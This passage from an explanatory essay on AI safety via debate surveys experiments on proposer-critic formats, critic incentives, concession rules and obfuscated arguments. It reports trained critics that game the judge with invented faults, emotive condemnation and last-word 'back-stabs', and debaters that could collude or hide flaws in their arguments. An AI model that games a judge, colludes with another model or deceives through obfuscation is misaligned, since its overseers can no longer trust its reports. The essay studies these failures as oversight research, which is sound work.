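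Ratings of the arguments themselves support the same conclusion. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side that model believed and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but this explanation comes from research on people, and they doubt how far it applies to models.

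Because the questions have no correct answers, the experiment cannot show whether pleasing the judge makes a model less accurate. It would if the judge favoured the truth on fewer questions than the model's own beliefs get right. Suppose a model's beliefs are right on 88 questions out of 100, and the judge reliably favours the truth on 70 of them and the falsehood on the other 30. A model that argues for what it believes gives 88 correct answers, but training it until it has learned exactly what persuades the judge reduces that to 70. If an opponent's objections lead the judge to favour the truth on 95 questions, the same training raises the model from 88 to 95.

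Letting the main speaker choose its answer therefore helps only if the judge, with any help the protocol provides, favours the truth more often than the speaker already does. In the 2026 mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge had no such help, and the lone speaker's answers got worse as its reward rose.

In open debate, that help comes from the antagonist, which cannot choose its side. Sides are no longer assigned by a coin flip that splits them evenly between true and false answers. If the protagonist is right on 88 questions out of 100, the antagonist has to attack a correct answer 88 times and can correct a mistake only 12 times. The better the protagonist becomes at choosing, the more of its practice the antagonist spends arguing for false answers.

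## Critics that must object and critics that may agree

In open debate, the antagonist needs an opposite answer to defend. A yes-or-no question has one, but a mathematics problem has many wrong answers and no single opposite. The proposer-critic format avoids this difficulty because the judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is correct.

The proposer always picks its own answer, so the reward can influence that choice. With only one proposer, two copies of a model can't end up with nothing to debate because they proposed the same solution, as happened in formats with two proposers. The rules only have to settle the critic's side, either by requiring it to object or by letting it agree.

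In the running example, suppose the judge rejects F after 70% of attacks on it and T after 30%. Under forced objection, the proposer then earns an average of 0.4 for T and −0.4 for F, the same as in open debate.

A critic has an easier task than an antagonist because it does not have to name a better answer, but this can make the judge's task harder. In the mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, the verdict depended only on Alice's final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A judge who agrees that a step is faulty still has to work out the answer alone. Late in training, Bob often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and the judge found these critiques convincing. He also quibbled over wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real, which sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

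### Training a critic that must object

In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters under a protocol that required the critic to object. An open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both proposer and critic. The judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one set of runs and the Qwen model itself in another. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and the algorithm compared each debater's reward with the average for the same role on the same question.

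They compared four ways of training the proposer:

- In consultancy, the judge scored the proposal without hearing a critic.
- In the short debate, the critic replied once.
- In the long debate, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic spoke again.
- In training on true labels, an answer key replaced the judge.

They expected consultancy to do worst and true labels to do best. With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy on unseen problems rose under all four methods, and both debate methods scored between consultancy and true labels. With the Qwen judge, accuracy also rose, but the four methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

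Wells and colleagues describe these runs as signs of life. The results come from one random seed and one set of problems. They also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they did not test a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer trained.

The judge's verdicts became less accurate even though the proposals improved. In the long debate with the Llama judge, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof without finding a real fault. In the long debate it also learned what Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.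 The critic developed the same habits with the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules: the critic always gains from a rejection, with no offsetting reward for honesty, and it has the last word. They suggest a large penalty for any critique that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements simultaneously. They do not know whether these changes would produce a sound protocol or only expose subtler failures.

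Neither repair is straightforward. To apply the penalty, somebody must decide when a critique is spurious, and the obvious candidate is the judge that the harsh language had already misled. Simultaneous statements stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the proposer's, but the critic could still save a new accusation for the end. American policy debate, a student competition format, forbids new arguments in the closing speeches and gives the last speech to the side that has to prove its case.

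Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge provide some evidence on the effect of having the last word. In these runs, giving Alice a rebuttal after Bob's critique kept the verdicts more accurate, and her answers became nearly as accurate as they were with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. The gain might come from the extra speech rather than from its position. In her rebuttals, Alice also resorted to capital letters, bold type and accusations against Bob.

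### Better answers from worse verdicts

It may seem odd that proposals could improve while the judge was rejecting more correct ones. The explanation is that training depends on how much more often right answers win than wrong ones, as in open debate. Some invented figures show how this can happen when 80% of the proposals are right:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts right answers | 90% | 30% |
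| Judge accepts wrong answers | 40% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 43% |
| Extra chance of winning with a right answer | 50 points | 25 points |

Late in training, this judge is less accurate than a coin toss, but a right answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by solving the problem correctly. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point, that proposer accuracy can rise even if judge accuracy does not, provided the verdicts remain informative on average.

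Right answers have still lost half their advantage in this example. If the critic found an accusation that worked equally well against right and wrong answers, the advantage would disappear and the proposer would stop learning to be correct. A developer without an answer key could not easily foresee this, since a falling win rate for the proposer might mean either that the critic was catching more errors or that it was inventing them.

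Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic may be acceptable if only the quality of the proposals matters. Kenton and colleagues similarly write that they mostly do not care what Bob does as long as Alice's first response is correct and aligned.

The judge did better in their own runs, where its verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer with Bob than without him, although Bob's reward also favoured rejection. Several differences might explain this. Their judge was more capable, solving about two thirds of the problems on its own, and their critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. They also think that Wells and colleagues, whose model found its problems easy from the start, limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) to compensate.

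Both experiments point to the same result without such restrictions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default, and theirs did so in early runs, before they limited the length of its critiques. A short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error, but it can be enough for a simple one. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and used a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that no permitted numbers could give the value she had found, and the judge rejected her answer.

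### How much a stronger critic adds

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to measure the effect of adding a critic separately from the effect of training it. For each question, the researchers drew 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge scored every solution-critique pair by the probability it gave to the solution being correct.

An unoptimised critic uses one of the 50 critiques, chosen at random. An optimised critic draws ten and keeps the one that lowers the judge's score most. The researchers calculated each solution's expected score against one of these critics, then selected a high-scoring solution from ten or more draws.

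Optimising the critic changes which solution is selected only if it changes the order of the scores. Suppose a right solution scores 0.7 and a wrong one 0.6 after a typical critique, but 0.5 and 0.1 after the harshest of ten. The harshest critique widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.4, but the right solution is selected either way.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and Qwen3.6-35B gave one-word verdicts on them. The main experiment used 28 questions, covering competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, and formal proofs in Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually failed.

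Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the ARC puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered the judge's errors on programming and Lean, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. Optimising that critic barely changed accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

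The study could have missed a small benefit from training the critic, because its estimates became noisier as optimisation increased. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. In a follow-up, extra critiques helped a great deal when the researchers averaged the judge's scores across them. Selecting the harshest critique added little beyond that, except on programming questions where the proposer could also reply.

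The critics in this study faced an extreme form of forced objection. Their prompts for programming and ARC included the instruction "You are forbidden from conceding." To save money, the researchers also turned off the model's private reasoning, so critics had to start listing flaws before looking for any. A critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

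Optimisation helped on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because the strongest critiques there identified an input on which the program failed. One of these programs had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with several arms. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the sample answer. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated the true answer as 6, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated it as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

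The true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first end point. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The formula was therefore wrong. The stronger critique led to the right verdict but got the arithmetic wrong. Selecting critiques by the judge's verdict rewards the conclusion whether or not the calculation is sound.

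### Letting the critic agree

A critic that may agree does not have to invent a flaw when it finds none. Elasky and colleagues tested this option without training any models. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic reasoned about it and committed to "agree" or "disagree". Both then gave two rounds of speeches, speaking simultaneously in each round so that neither could see the other's current speech. The judge decided whether the solution was right.

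They compared this with open consultancy. They sampled 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competition tasks with improved tests, and took 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each pairing, the debaters were copies of a stronger model and the judge was a weaker model from the same family.

Their main measure was macro-F1. For "correct" verdicts, precision (P) is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall (R) is the share of correct solutions that receive one. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge cannot do well by recognising only the more common kind of solution.

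| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge approves a wrong answer: consultancy → debate | Critic endorses a wrong answer | Critic rejects a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
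| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 13.0% | 10.7% |

The last three columns give percentages of all questions. Debate significantly improved the judge's macro-F1 in the first three pairings but not in the last two. In the first three, it cut false approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. The reduction in false approvals is larger as a share of the wrong answers alone. For example, the larger Qwen judge approved about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate.

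False approvals matter most if the verdicts will be used as rewards, because each one reinforces a wrong answer. Consultancy made judges more willing to approve solutions in general, while a critic gave them specific reasons to reject the bad ones. In one debate, a program accepted totals as low as n where the smallest possible total was 2n − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge then constructed a failing input that neither debater had mentioned.

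Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings. To see how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus classify transcripts, although no person checked its classifications. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was 0, but the judge dismissed the warning by describing a special case for n = 0 that was not in the code.

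Debate's advantage also depended on how well the judge could work alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, a simpler judge prompt reduced the advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Keeping the original prompt but using a judge as large as the debaters reduced it to 3.3. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The advantage shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while scores after debate hardly changed.

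Extra speeches from the proposer's side were no substitute for a critic. A second consultant, who wrote and defended another solution, made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. Rebuttals in debate also contributed little. On 94–99% of questions in the three pairings that benefited, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening speech gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not test.

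In June 2026, Elasky and co-authors added three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen models and for gpt-oss, but not significantly for the smaller Qwen models. For gpt-oss, however, the judge did just as well when it saw only the proposer's solution (macro-F1 of 0.750, against 0.746 for debate), so debate had only avoided the harm done by a persuasive consultant.

### When the critic agrees too easily

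The critic's mistakes tend to become the judge's mistakes. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. A further analysis by the same team compared judges' recall when the critic was right with their recall when it was wrong:

| Debaters / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
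| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Harder questions may explain part of the drop, since those are the ones critics get wrong. But judges were told to check solutions independently, and when the critic was wrong, they failed to correct it about half the time.

Critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions, which they did on 7–20% of all questions. They usually rejected right ones much less often. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review wrong endorsements. In at least 85% of those it reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's approach and checked the answer against that approach instead of against the problem.

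Others have noticed the same tendency in models prompted, but not trained, to debate. A former university debating champion who has experimented with AI debate reports that AI debaters are too eager to agree and struggle to adopt a debater's incentives. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob often conceded early. When they prompted him to mislead the judge, he at first missed some of Alice's blatant errors and even conceded to obviously flawed mathematics.

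A more aggressive prompt could reduce this agreement, but the former champion warns that an aggressive persona might bring other bad habits or lead to tricks that exploit the judge. Critics that are free to agree can also object wrongly. On programming problems, they rejected correct solutions on 3–11% of questions, usually after tracing the code incorrectly. A judge that doesn't run the program may find such a trace convincing. On ARC puzzles, where the worked examples make an invented rule easier to refute, they rejected correct solutions on less than 2% of questions.

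For this reason, Elasky and colleagues recommend letting critics agree and letting judges conclude that neither debater has supported its position. They want critics to challenge only claims that somebody can check.

### A debate or an assisted grader

Julian Michael raised two objections to the study. He worried that F1 favours debate because a judge can score higher by balancing approvals and rejections, even without knowing anything. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random has about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score worse for this reason alone.

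Elasky replied by calculating scores for judges who guessed at random but approved solutions as often as the real judges had. For the larger Qwen pairing on programming, such judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so chance explains about 1 point of the 14-point gain.

He also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. J is zero for a judge that guesses, however often it approves. Debate's advantage remained significant in all five pairings where macro-F1 had shown an advantage, including the two on mathematics.

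Elasky's reply about the metric is convincing. Youden's J is also a right answer's chance of winning minus a wrong answer's, which is the quantity that matters most for training the proposer. It equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. For the larger Qwen pairing on programming, balanced accuracy was 14.3 points higher in debate than in consultancy, so a right answer's advantage over a wrong one was about 29 points larger.

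Michael also objected that this format is no longer adversarial debate. The critic reasons its way to a position, and both debaters can see those reasons for the rest of the discussion. To him it sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with other models set up to help it. He thought research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial setting. Elasky accepted that the format was collaborative and said the team hoped to train models with both zero-sum and mixed-sum rewards.

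This objection limits what the results can show about training. The prompted critic had no reward for departing from its honest assessment, so the experiment measured how well it could recognise errors, not whether it would report them when a different report earned a higher reward. In the mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, the reward for rejection overrode the instructions, so Bob ended up making the same kinds of attacks whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or never to suggest that a solution was correct.

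They also tried debates that allowed draws. In these preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. They give few details, so the result is weak evidence about how to reward a draw.

### A reward for agreement

Elasky and his co-authors have proposed a mixed-sum reward that could keep critics using the option to agree after training. If the critic disagrees, one debater wins and the other loses, as usual. If it agrees, neither receives anything when the agreed answer is right, and both lose when it is wrong.

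The running example shows when a critic would agree under this reward. Let b now stand for the critic's belief, as a probability, that the proposer's answer is right. If the critic disagrees with a right answer, it earns −0.4 on average, and if it disagrees with a wrong one, it earns 0.4. Disagreeing is therefore worth

b × (−0.4) + (1 − b) × 0.4 = 0.4(1 − 2b).

Suppose somebody catches every shared error and each one costs both debaters 1. Agreeing is then worth −(1 − b), because the critic loses 1 whenever the answer is wrong. It does best to agree when

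−(1 − b) > 0.4(1 − 2b), which means b > 1.4/1.8 ≈ 0.78.

A critic that is 70% sure the answer is right would still object, because it expects to lose 0.16 by objecting and 0.30 by agreeing. The reward therefore pushes a critic that is between 50% and 78% sure to argue against an answer it considers probably correct, although this happens less often than it would with forced objection.

If nobody catches shared errors, agreeing is always worth 0. The critic then agrees whenever b is above 0.5, so its stance matches its belief, but shared errors cost nothing. More generally, if somebody catches a share d of them, the critic agrees when

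b > (0.4 + d) / (0.8 + d).

| Share of shared errors caught (d) | Critic agrees when b is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

The threshold also depends on how good the judge is. If all shared errors are caught but p is only 0.55, a critic loses little by making a bad objection, so it agrees only when b is above 0.92. With a better judge (p = 0.9), the threshold falls to 0.69.

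Letting the critic agree weakens the proposer's incentive to be right. Against a critic that always recognises the truth, a right answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns −0.4, which is half the 0.8 difference under forced objection. Many debates would also produce no reward, since the critic agreed in 67–82% of debates in the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested on programming and ARC.

When nobody catches shared errors, the average payoffs are the same as under free choice. Both debaters get 0 for backing the same answer, whether it is T or F. If both believe F, the proposer could earn 0.4 by switching to T, because the critic would object and usually lose. But training can reinforce that switch only if the proposer sometimes makes it.

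The prompts in the experiment told the debaters about a more generous rule, under which both could win if the critic agreed with a correct solution. Suppose such a win is worth 1, and every shared error is caught and scores −1. If the critic believes the solution is correct with probability b, agreeing is worth b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 on average. The critic then agrees exactly when b is above 0.5, so it has no incentive to object to a solution it thinks is probably correct.

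This rule is much more dangerous when detection fails. If the judge approves everything the debaters agree on, agreeing always earns 1, while disagreeing earns at most 0.4 on average. The critic would therefore endorse every answer, and the proposer would win whatever it answered. Irving and colleagues feared such collusion when they rejected a joint reward for honesty. Giving no reward for agreement removes this incentive, but the error can still go unnoticed.

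### Who could notice a shared error

An experimenter with an answer key can find every error the two debaters share, but a developer who had one could also train the proposer on it directly, without a debate. On questions where nobody knows the truth, someone other than the debaters has to notice that both are wrong.

The judge could overrule a mistaken agreement, since it gives a verdict on the solution even when the debaters agree. But in that case no one argues against the solution. In their February experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong. The later ARC results also suggest that judges seldom overrule a mistaken agreement. With the Gemini models, critics endorsed wrong answers on 8.3% of questions, and judges approved wrong answers at the same rate.

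A more suspicious judge would also penalise some correct agreements. In one debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, both debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that did not exist. Such false alarms make agreement riskier even when the answer is right. If the judge catches half of all shared errors and wrongly penalises a tenth of correct agreements, the critic's threshold rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

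Human experts could audit a random sample of agreements. If they checked one in twenty and the penalty were twenty times as large, the expected penalty for a shared error would be the same as if they checked every agreement. This saves effort, but it only works on questions that experts can answer given enough time.

A critic from another developer might catch errors that a copy of the proposer would miss. All the pairings above used debaters and judges from the same family, and the proposer and critic were copies of one model. Elasky thought such models would probably miss the same errors, and the team planned to test mixed families.

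The developer could also send every answer the first critic agrees with to a second critic that must object. In the running example, the judge would then reject 70% of the wrong answers but also 30% of the right ones. If the first critic loses 1 for each rejection, its expected reward for agreeing is −0.7(1 − b) − 0.3b, and it agrees only when b is above 0.92. This would bring back forced objection for most answers, along with the critic's incentive to invent faults.

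A developer could instead train critics on questions with known answers and hope that their skill carries over to other questions. Kenton and colleagues tried such training on mathematics, using solutions from a fixed model. When they rewarded Bob for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well on unseen problems. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. A critic that detects a shared error may therefore still fail to persuade the judge.

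## Conceding a point or the whole debate

A critic that can choose to agree makes that choice before the speeches begin. During the debate, a debater may find that it took the wrong side or made a mistaken claim. It can then concede the whole debate, or concede the claim and defend the rest of its case. Rewards that encourage debaters to admit small mistakes may not make them any more likely to concede the whole debate.

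### When resigning pays

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues would end a debate when one debater resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. They would not end it when the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge may not know what is still missing. Switching to a new answer partway through also counts as admitting defeat.

The rewards in that game give a debater no reason to resign. Resigning counts as a loss, so with the running example's rewards of +1 and −1, it is worth −1. A debater who argues on with a chance q of winning expects 2q − 1, which is higher than −1 whenever q is above zero and equal to it when q is zero. With a 1% chance of winning, for example, arguing on is worth 0.02 more than resigning.

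A designer could pay debaters to resign. If a debater that concedes receives k, conceding is the better choice when

k > 2q − 1, which means q < (1 + k)/2.

With k = −0.5, a debater concedes once its chance of winning falls below 25%. In the running example, the debater defending F starts with a 30% chance, so it argues. If its opponent's first speech cuts that to 20%, continuing is worth −0.6 on average, which is less than the −0.5 it gets for conceding, so it concedes. With k = 0, it would concede whenever it was more likely to lose than to win.

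The threshold depends on the debater's chance of persuading the judge, not on whether its answer is true. One judge in the running example is always wrong on three questions in ten. A debater defending the true answer to one of those questions cannot win, so it concedes for any k above −1. It may also concede before making its case, in which case the transcript contains nothing to alert someone who checks the verdict later.

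Concessions can also allow collusion if the opponent still receives the full +1. The two rewards then add up to 1 + k, or 0.5 when k is −0.5. Two copies of a model that took turns conceding would average 0.25 each, compared with 0 if they argued every debate to the end. Neither copy gains by conceding a single evenly matched debate, so they would have to coordinate across debates to collude this way.

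Giving the opponent only 0.5 makes the game zero-sum again, but it can give the likely winner a reason to hide its strongest argument until the opponent can no longer concede. A debater that is 90% likely to win expects 0.8 if the debate continues but gets only 0.5 if its opponent resigns.

Penalizing concession less than defeat also weakens the incentive to choose the right answer. Suppose the debater defending F learns, after one exchange, that its chance of winning is either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. Without a separate payoff for conceding, its expected payoffs in those cases are 0 and −0.8, which average to the usual −0.4. If k is −0.5, it concedes in the second case and its average rises to −0.25. In the zero-sum version, the expected payoff for defending T is then 0.25, so T's advantage over F shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5.

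### Whether beaten debaters need a reason to concede

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued that they do. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. A dishonest defeater may convince the judge for a while, but it has a defeater of its own. Under win-or-lose scoring, a beaten debater has an incentive to keep producing dishonest replies, and the verdict may depend on who speaks last.

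Demski's alternative scores each turn separately. The judge evaluates the newest contribution, assuming for the moment that nobody will refute it. If it appears to defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it gains 1 point and whoever made the previous argument loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns 0. Points add up across turns, and the debate may stop at random after any turn.

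In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move somewhere that forbids pets, and recommends doughnuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes, and both finish on −1, having each gained 1 point and lost 2. The second would have done better to accept the kitten at the start.

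The penalty must be larger than the gain for this to work. Let s be the chance that the debate stops before the opponent can expose a lie. If the penalty were 1, a convincing lie would be worth

1 − (1 − s) = s,

which is never negative, so a debater would always try it. With a penalty of 2, the lie is worth

1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1,

which is negative whenever s is below one half. A debater that expects its opponent to expose the lie then prefers to concede. Because the judge scores each turn separately, a debater that has already lied once has no extra reason to lie again in defence of the first lie.

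Two honest debaters would concede as soon as the rules allowed. Demski acknowledges that this leaves less training data for the later speeches, in which the system has to learn to defeat dishonest objections. The loss might be limited, because the second debater still gains by speaking up whenever the first makes a mistake.

Vojtěch Kovařík had concluded the opposite, that the rewards must stay zero-sum. In an example that Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but keeps quiet if it makes both debaters lose. Demski agreed that a similar problem could affect the new scoring. If a convincing reply always exists, each debater can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2, and a debater that distrusts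 its opponent may resign early to avoid the losses.

One of Rohin Shah's objections in the comments was that a beaten debater who keeps arguing does not necessarily win. If dishonest debaters eventually run out of convincing replies, the honest one gets the last word, so ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty.

Shah also objected that the new scoring adds equilibria in which debaters are dishonest. In one example, the first speaker lies and can answer any honest objection with another convincing lie. The second speaker gets 0 for conceding, but if it exposes the lie, it gains 1 point and then loses 2. It therefore concedes, and the judge never hears the objection. Under zero-sum scoring, the second speaker would have tried to expose the lie.

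Shah argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. In that case, the judge would see nothing that distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones.

Demski largely accepted the criticism, adding a note that the post does not provide much of an argument for non-zero-sum scoring. Demski still hoped that convincing lies, even if they always exist, would be harder to find during training than honest objections. But the difficulty of finding such lies would also discourage endless lying under ordinary scoring, so it does little to support a special reward for conceding.

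In the exchange, Shah also corrected Demski's assumption that a zero-sum debate always needs a dishonest player. He pointed out that both debaters can be honest when they choose their answers simultaneously, as free choice allows.

### Ceding one objection

A debater can concede one claim and still win the debate, so it may do so without any extra reward. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, developed rules for such concessions at OpenAI. They had people debate short but tricky physics questions before non-expert judges, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a worse one.

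Their first debates had few rules and did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The researchers replaced free discussion with rounds:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims.
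2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater cedes or challenges the objections against it. A ceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. When nobody has challenged an objection, or the debate has reached a set number of rounds, the judge decides the latest round.

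If there were several challenged objections, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which one to pursue, to be conservative.

A smaller prime-counting debate than the one in the 2018 proposal illustrates the rules. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. The dishonest debater claims that five of them are no larger than 10, and the honest one objects that there are only four. The dishonest debater challenges this objection, and the next round narrows the dispute to whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. The judge checks the few numbers in that range and finds only 7. If the dishonest debater had conceded the objection, it would have had to find its missing prime between 10 and 20.

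A debater decides whether to cede by comparing its chances of winning if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose an honest debater has misstated a figure. It might have a 10% chance of winning a round about that figure, but a 60% chance if it admits the mistake and the judge weighs the rest of its argument. Ceding is then the better choice, even though the reward is still +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Ceding would not be the better choice under the rule that Irving and colleagues suggested, which lets a debater win by finding a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Admitting any mistake would then risk losing the whole debate.

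Debaters can also abandon a claim without admitting it. One physics debate concerns an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. No single meaning of "the iceberg" supports both steps, so the debater switches between two. It says the term means only the ice if the opponent disputes that the displacement increases, and that it includes the air if the opponent disputes that the water spills over.

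Barnes and colleagues let a debater cross-examine a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the original statement. The copy has no information about which step was later attacked, so it cannot choose the meaning that best avoids the attack. The honest debater can then attack whichever step the answer undermines, or show the judge that the answers are inconsistent. The effect is similar to precommitment, but it covers the meaning of every claim as well as the final answer.

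### What silence tells the judge

If the debate ends early because nobody has challenged an objection, the judge must assume under the rules that they would probably have accepted each ceded objection if the debaters had argued about it. The judge must also assume that they would probably not have accepted any obvious objection to the other claims.

Both assumptions are about what the judge would accept, and a concession can show only that. Even when a claim is true, a debater may concede an objection to it because the claim would take too long to defend.

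Under a further instruction, the judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim that both accept must be true. Barnes and colleagues admit that this assumption may be false in practice, but argue that it does not affect optimal play as long as a judge who follows the instruction prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They had not worked out its effect on training, where two copies of a model may share a mistaken belief and the judge would treat their agreement as proof.

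Barnes and Christiano later added a small score penalty for opening another round. If neither debater accepts the penalty, the debate ends. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the penalty is 0.5. Suppose also that a debater will certainly lose if the debate stops now, but has probability q of winning if it continues. Its expected score is 2q − 1.5 for continuing and −1 for stopping, so continuing is better only if q is above 0.25. The threshold is the same for a debater that receives −0.5 for conceding. However, an honest debater that needs another round to expose a lie also has to take the penalty.

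### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cede-or-challenge rules work only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. In an obfuscated argument, the debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot find the false step. Barnes and colleagues had already identified a version of this problem in arguments too big for either debater to understand. Under their rules, the judge treats an argument as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it.

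*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but finding the number's factors may be far beyond any practical computer. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that each range contains no factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which.

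The honest debater has no good move if it can't tell which one of its opponent's ten claims is false. If it attacks one at random, it has a 10% chance of picking the false one. If the opponent then divides that claim's range into ten, and does the same again in a third round, the chance of finding the flaw falls to 1 in 1,000. If the honest debater raises no objection, the judge, as instructed, counts its silence as evidence for all ten claims.

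An honest debater could say that its opponent's long argument must be wrong somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument that is correct. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will look sound. Giving debaters an incentive to concede makes the problem worse. With k = −0.5, an honest debater with a 10% chance of winning would resign even though it knows its opponent's conclusion is false.

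These arguments are not only a theoretical worry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that they emerged naturally when Barnes ran debates between people.

### Stating a probability

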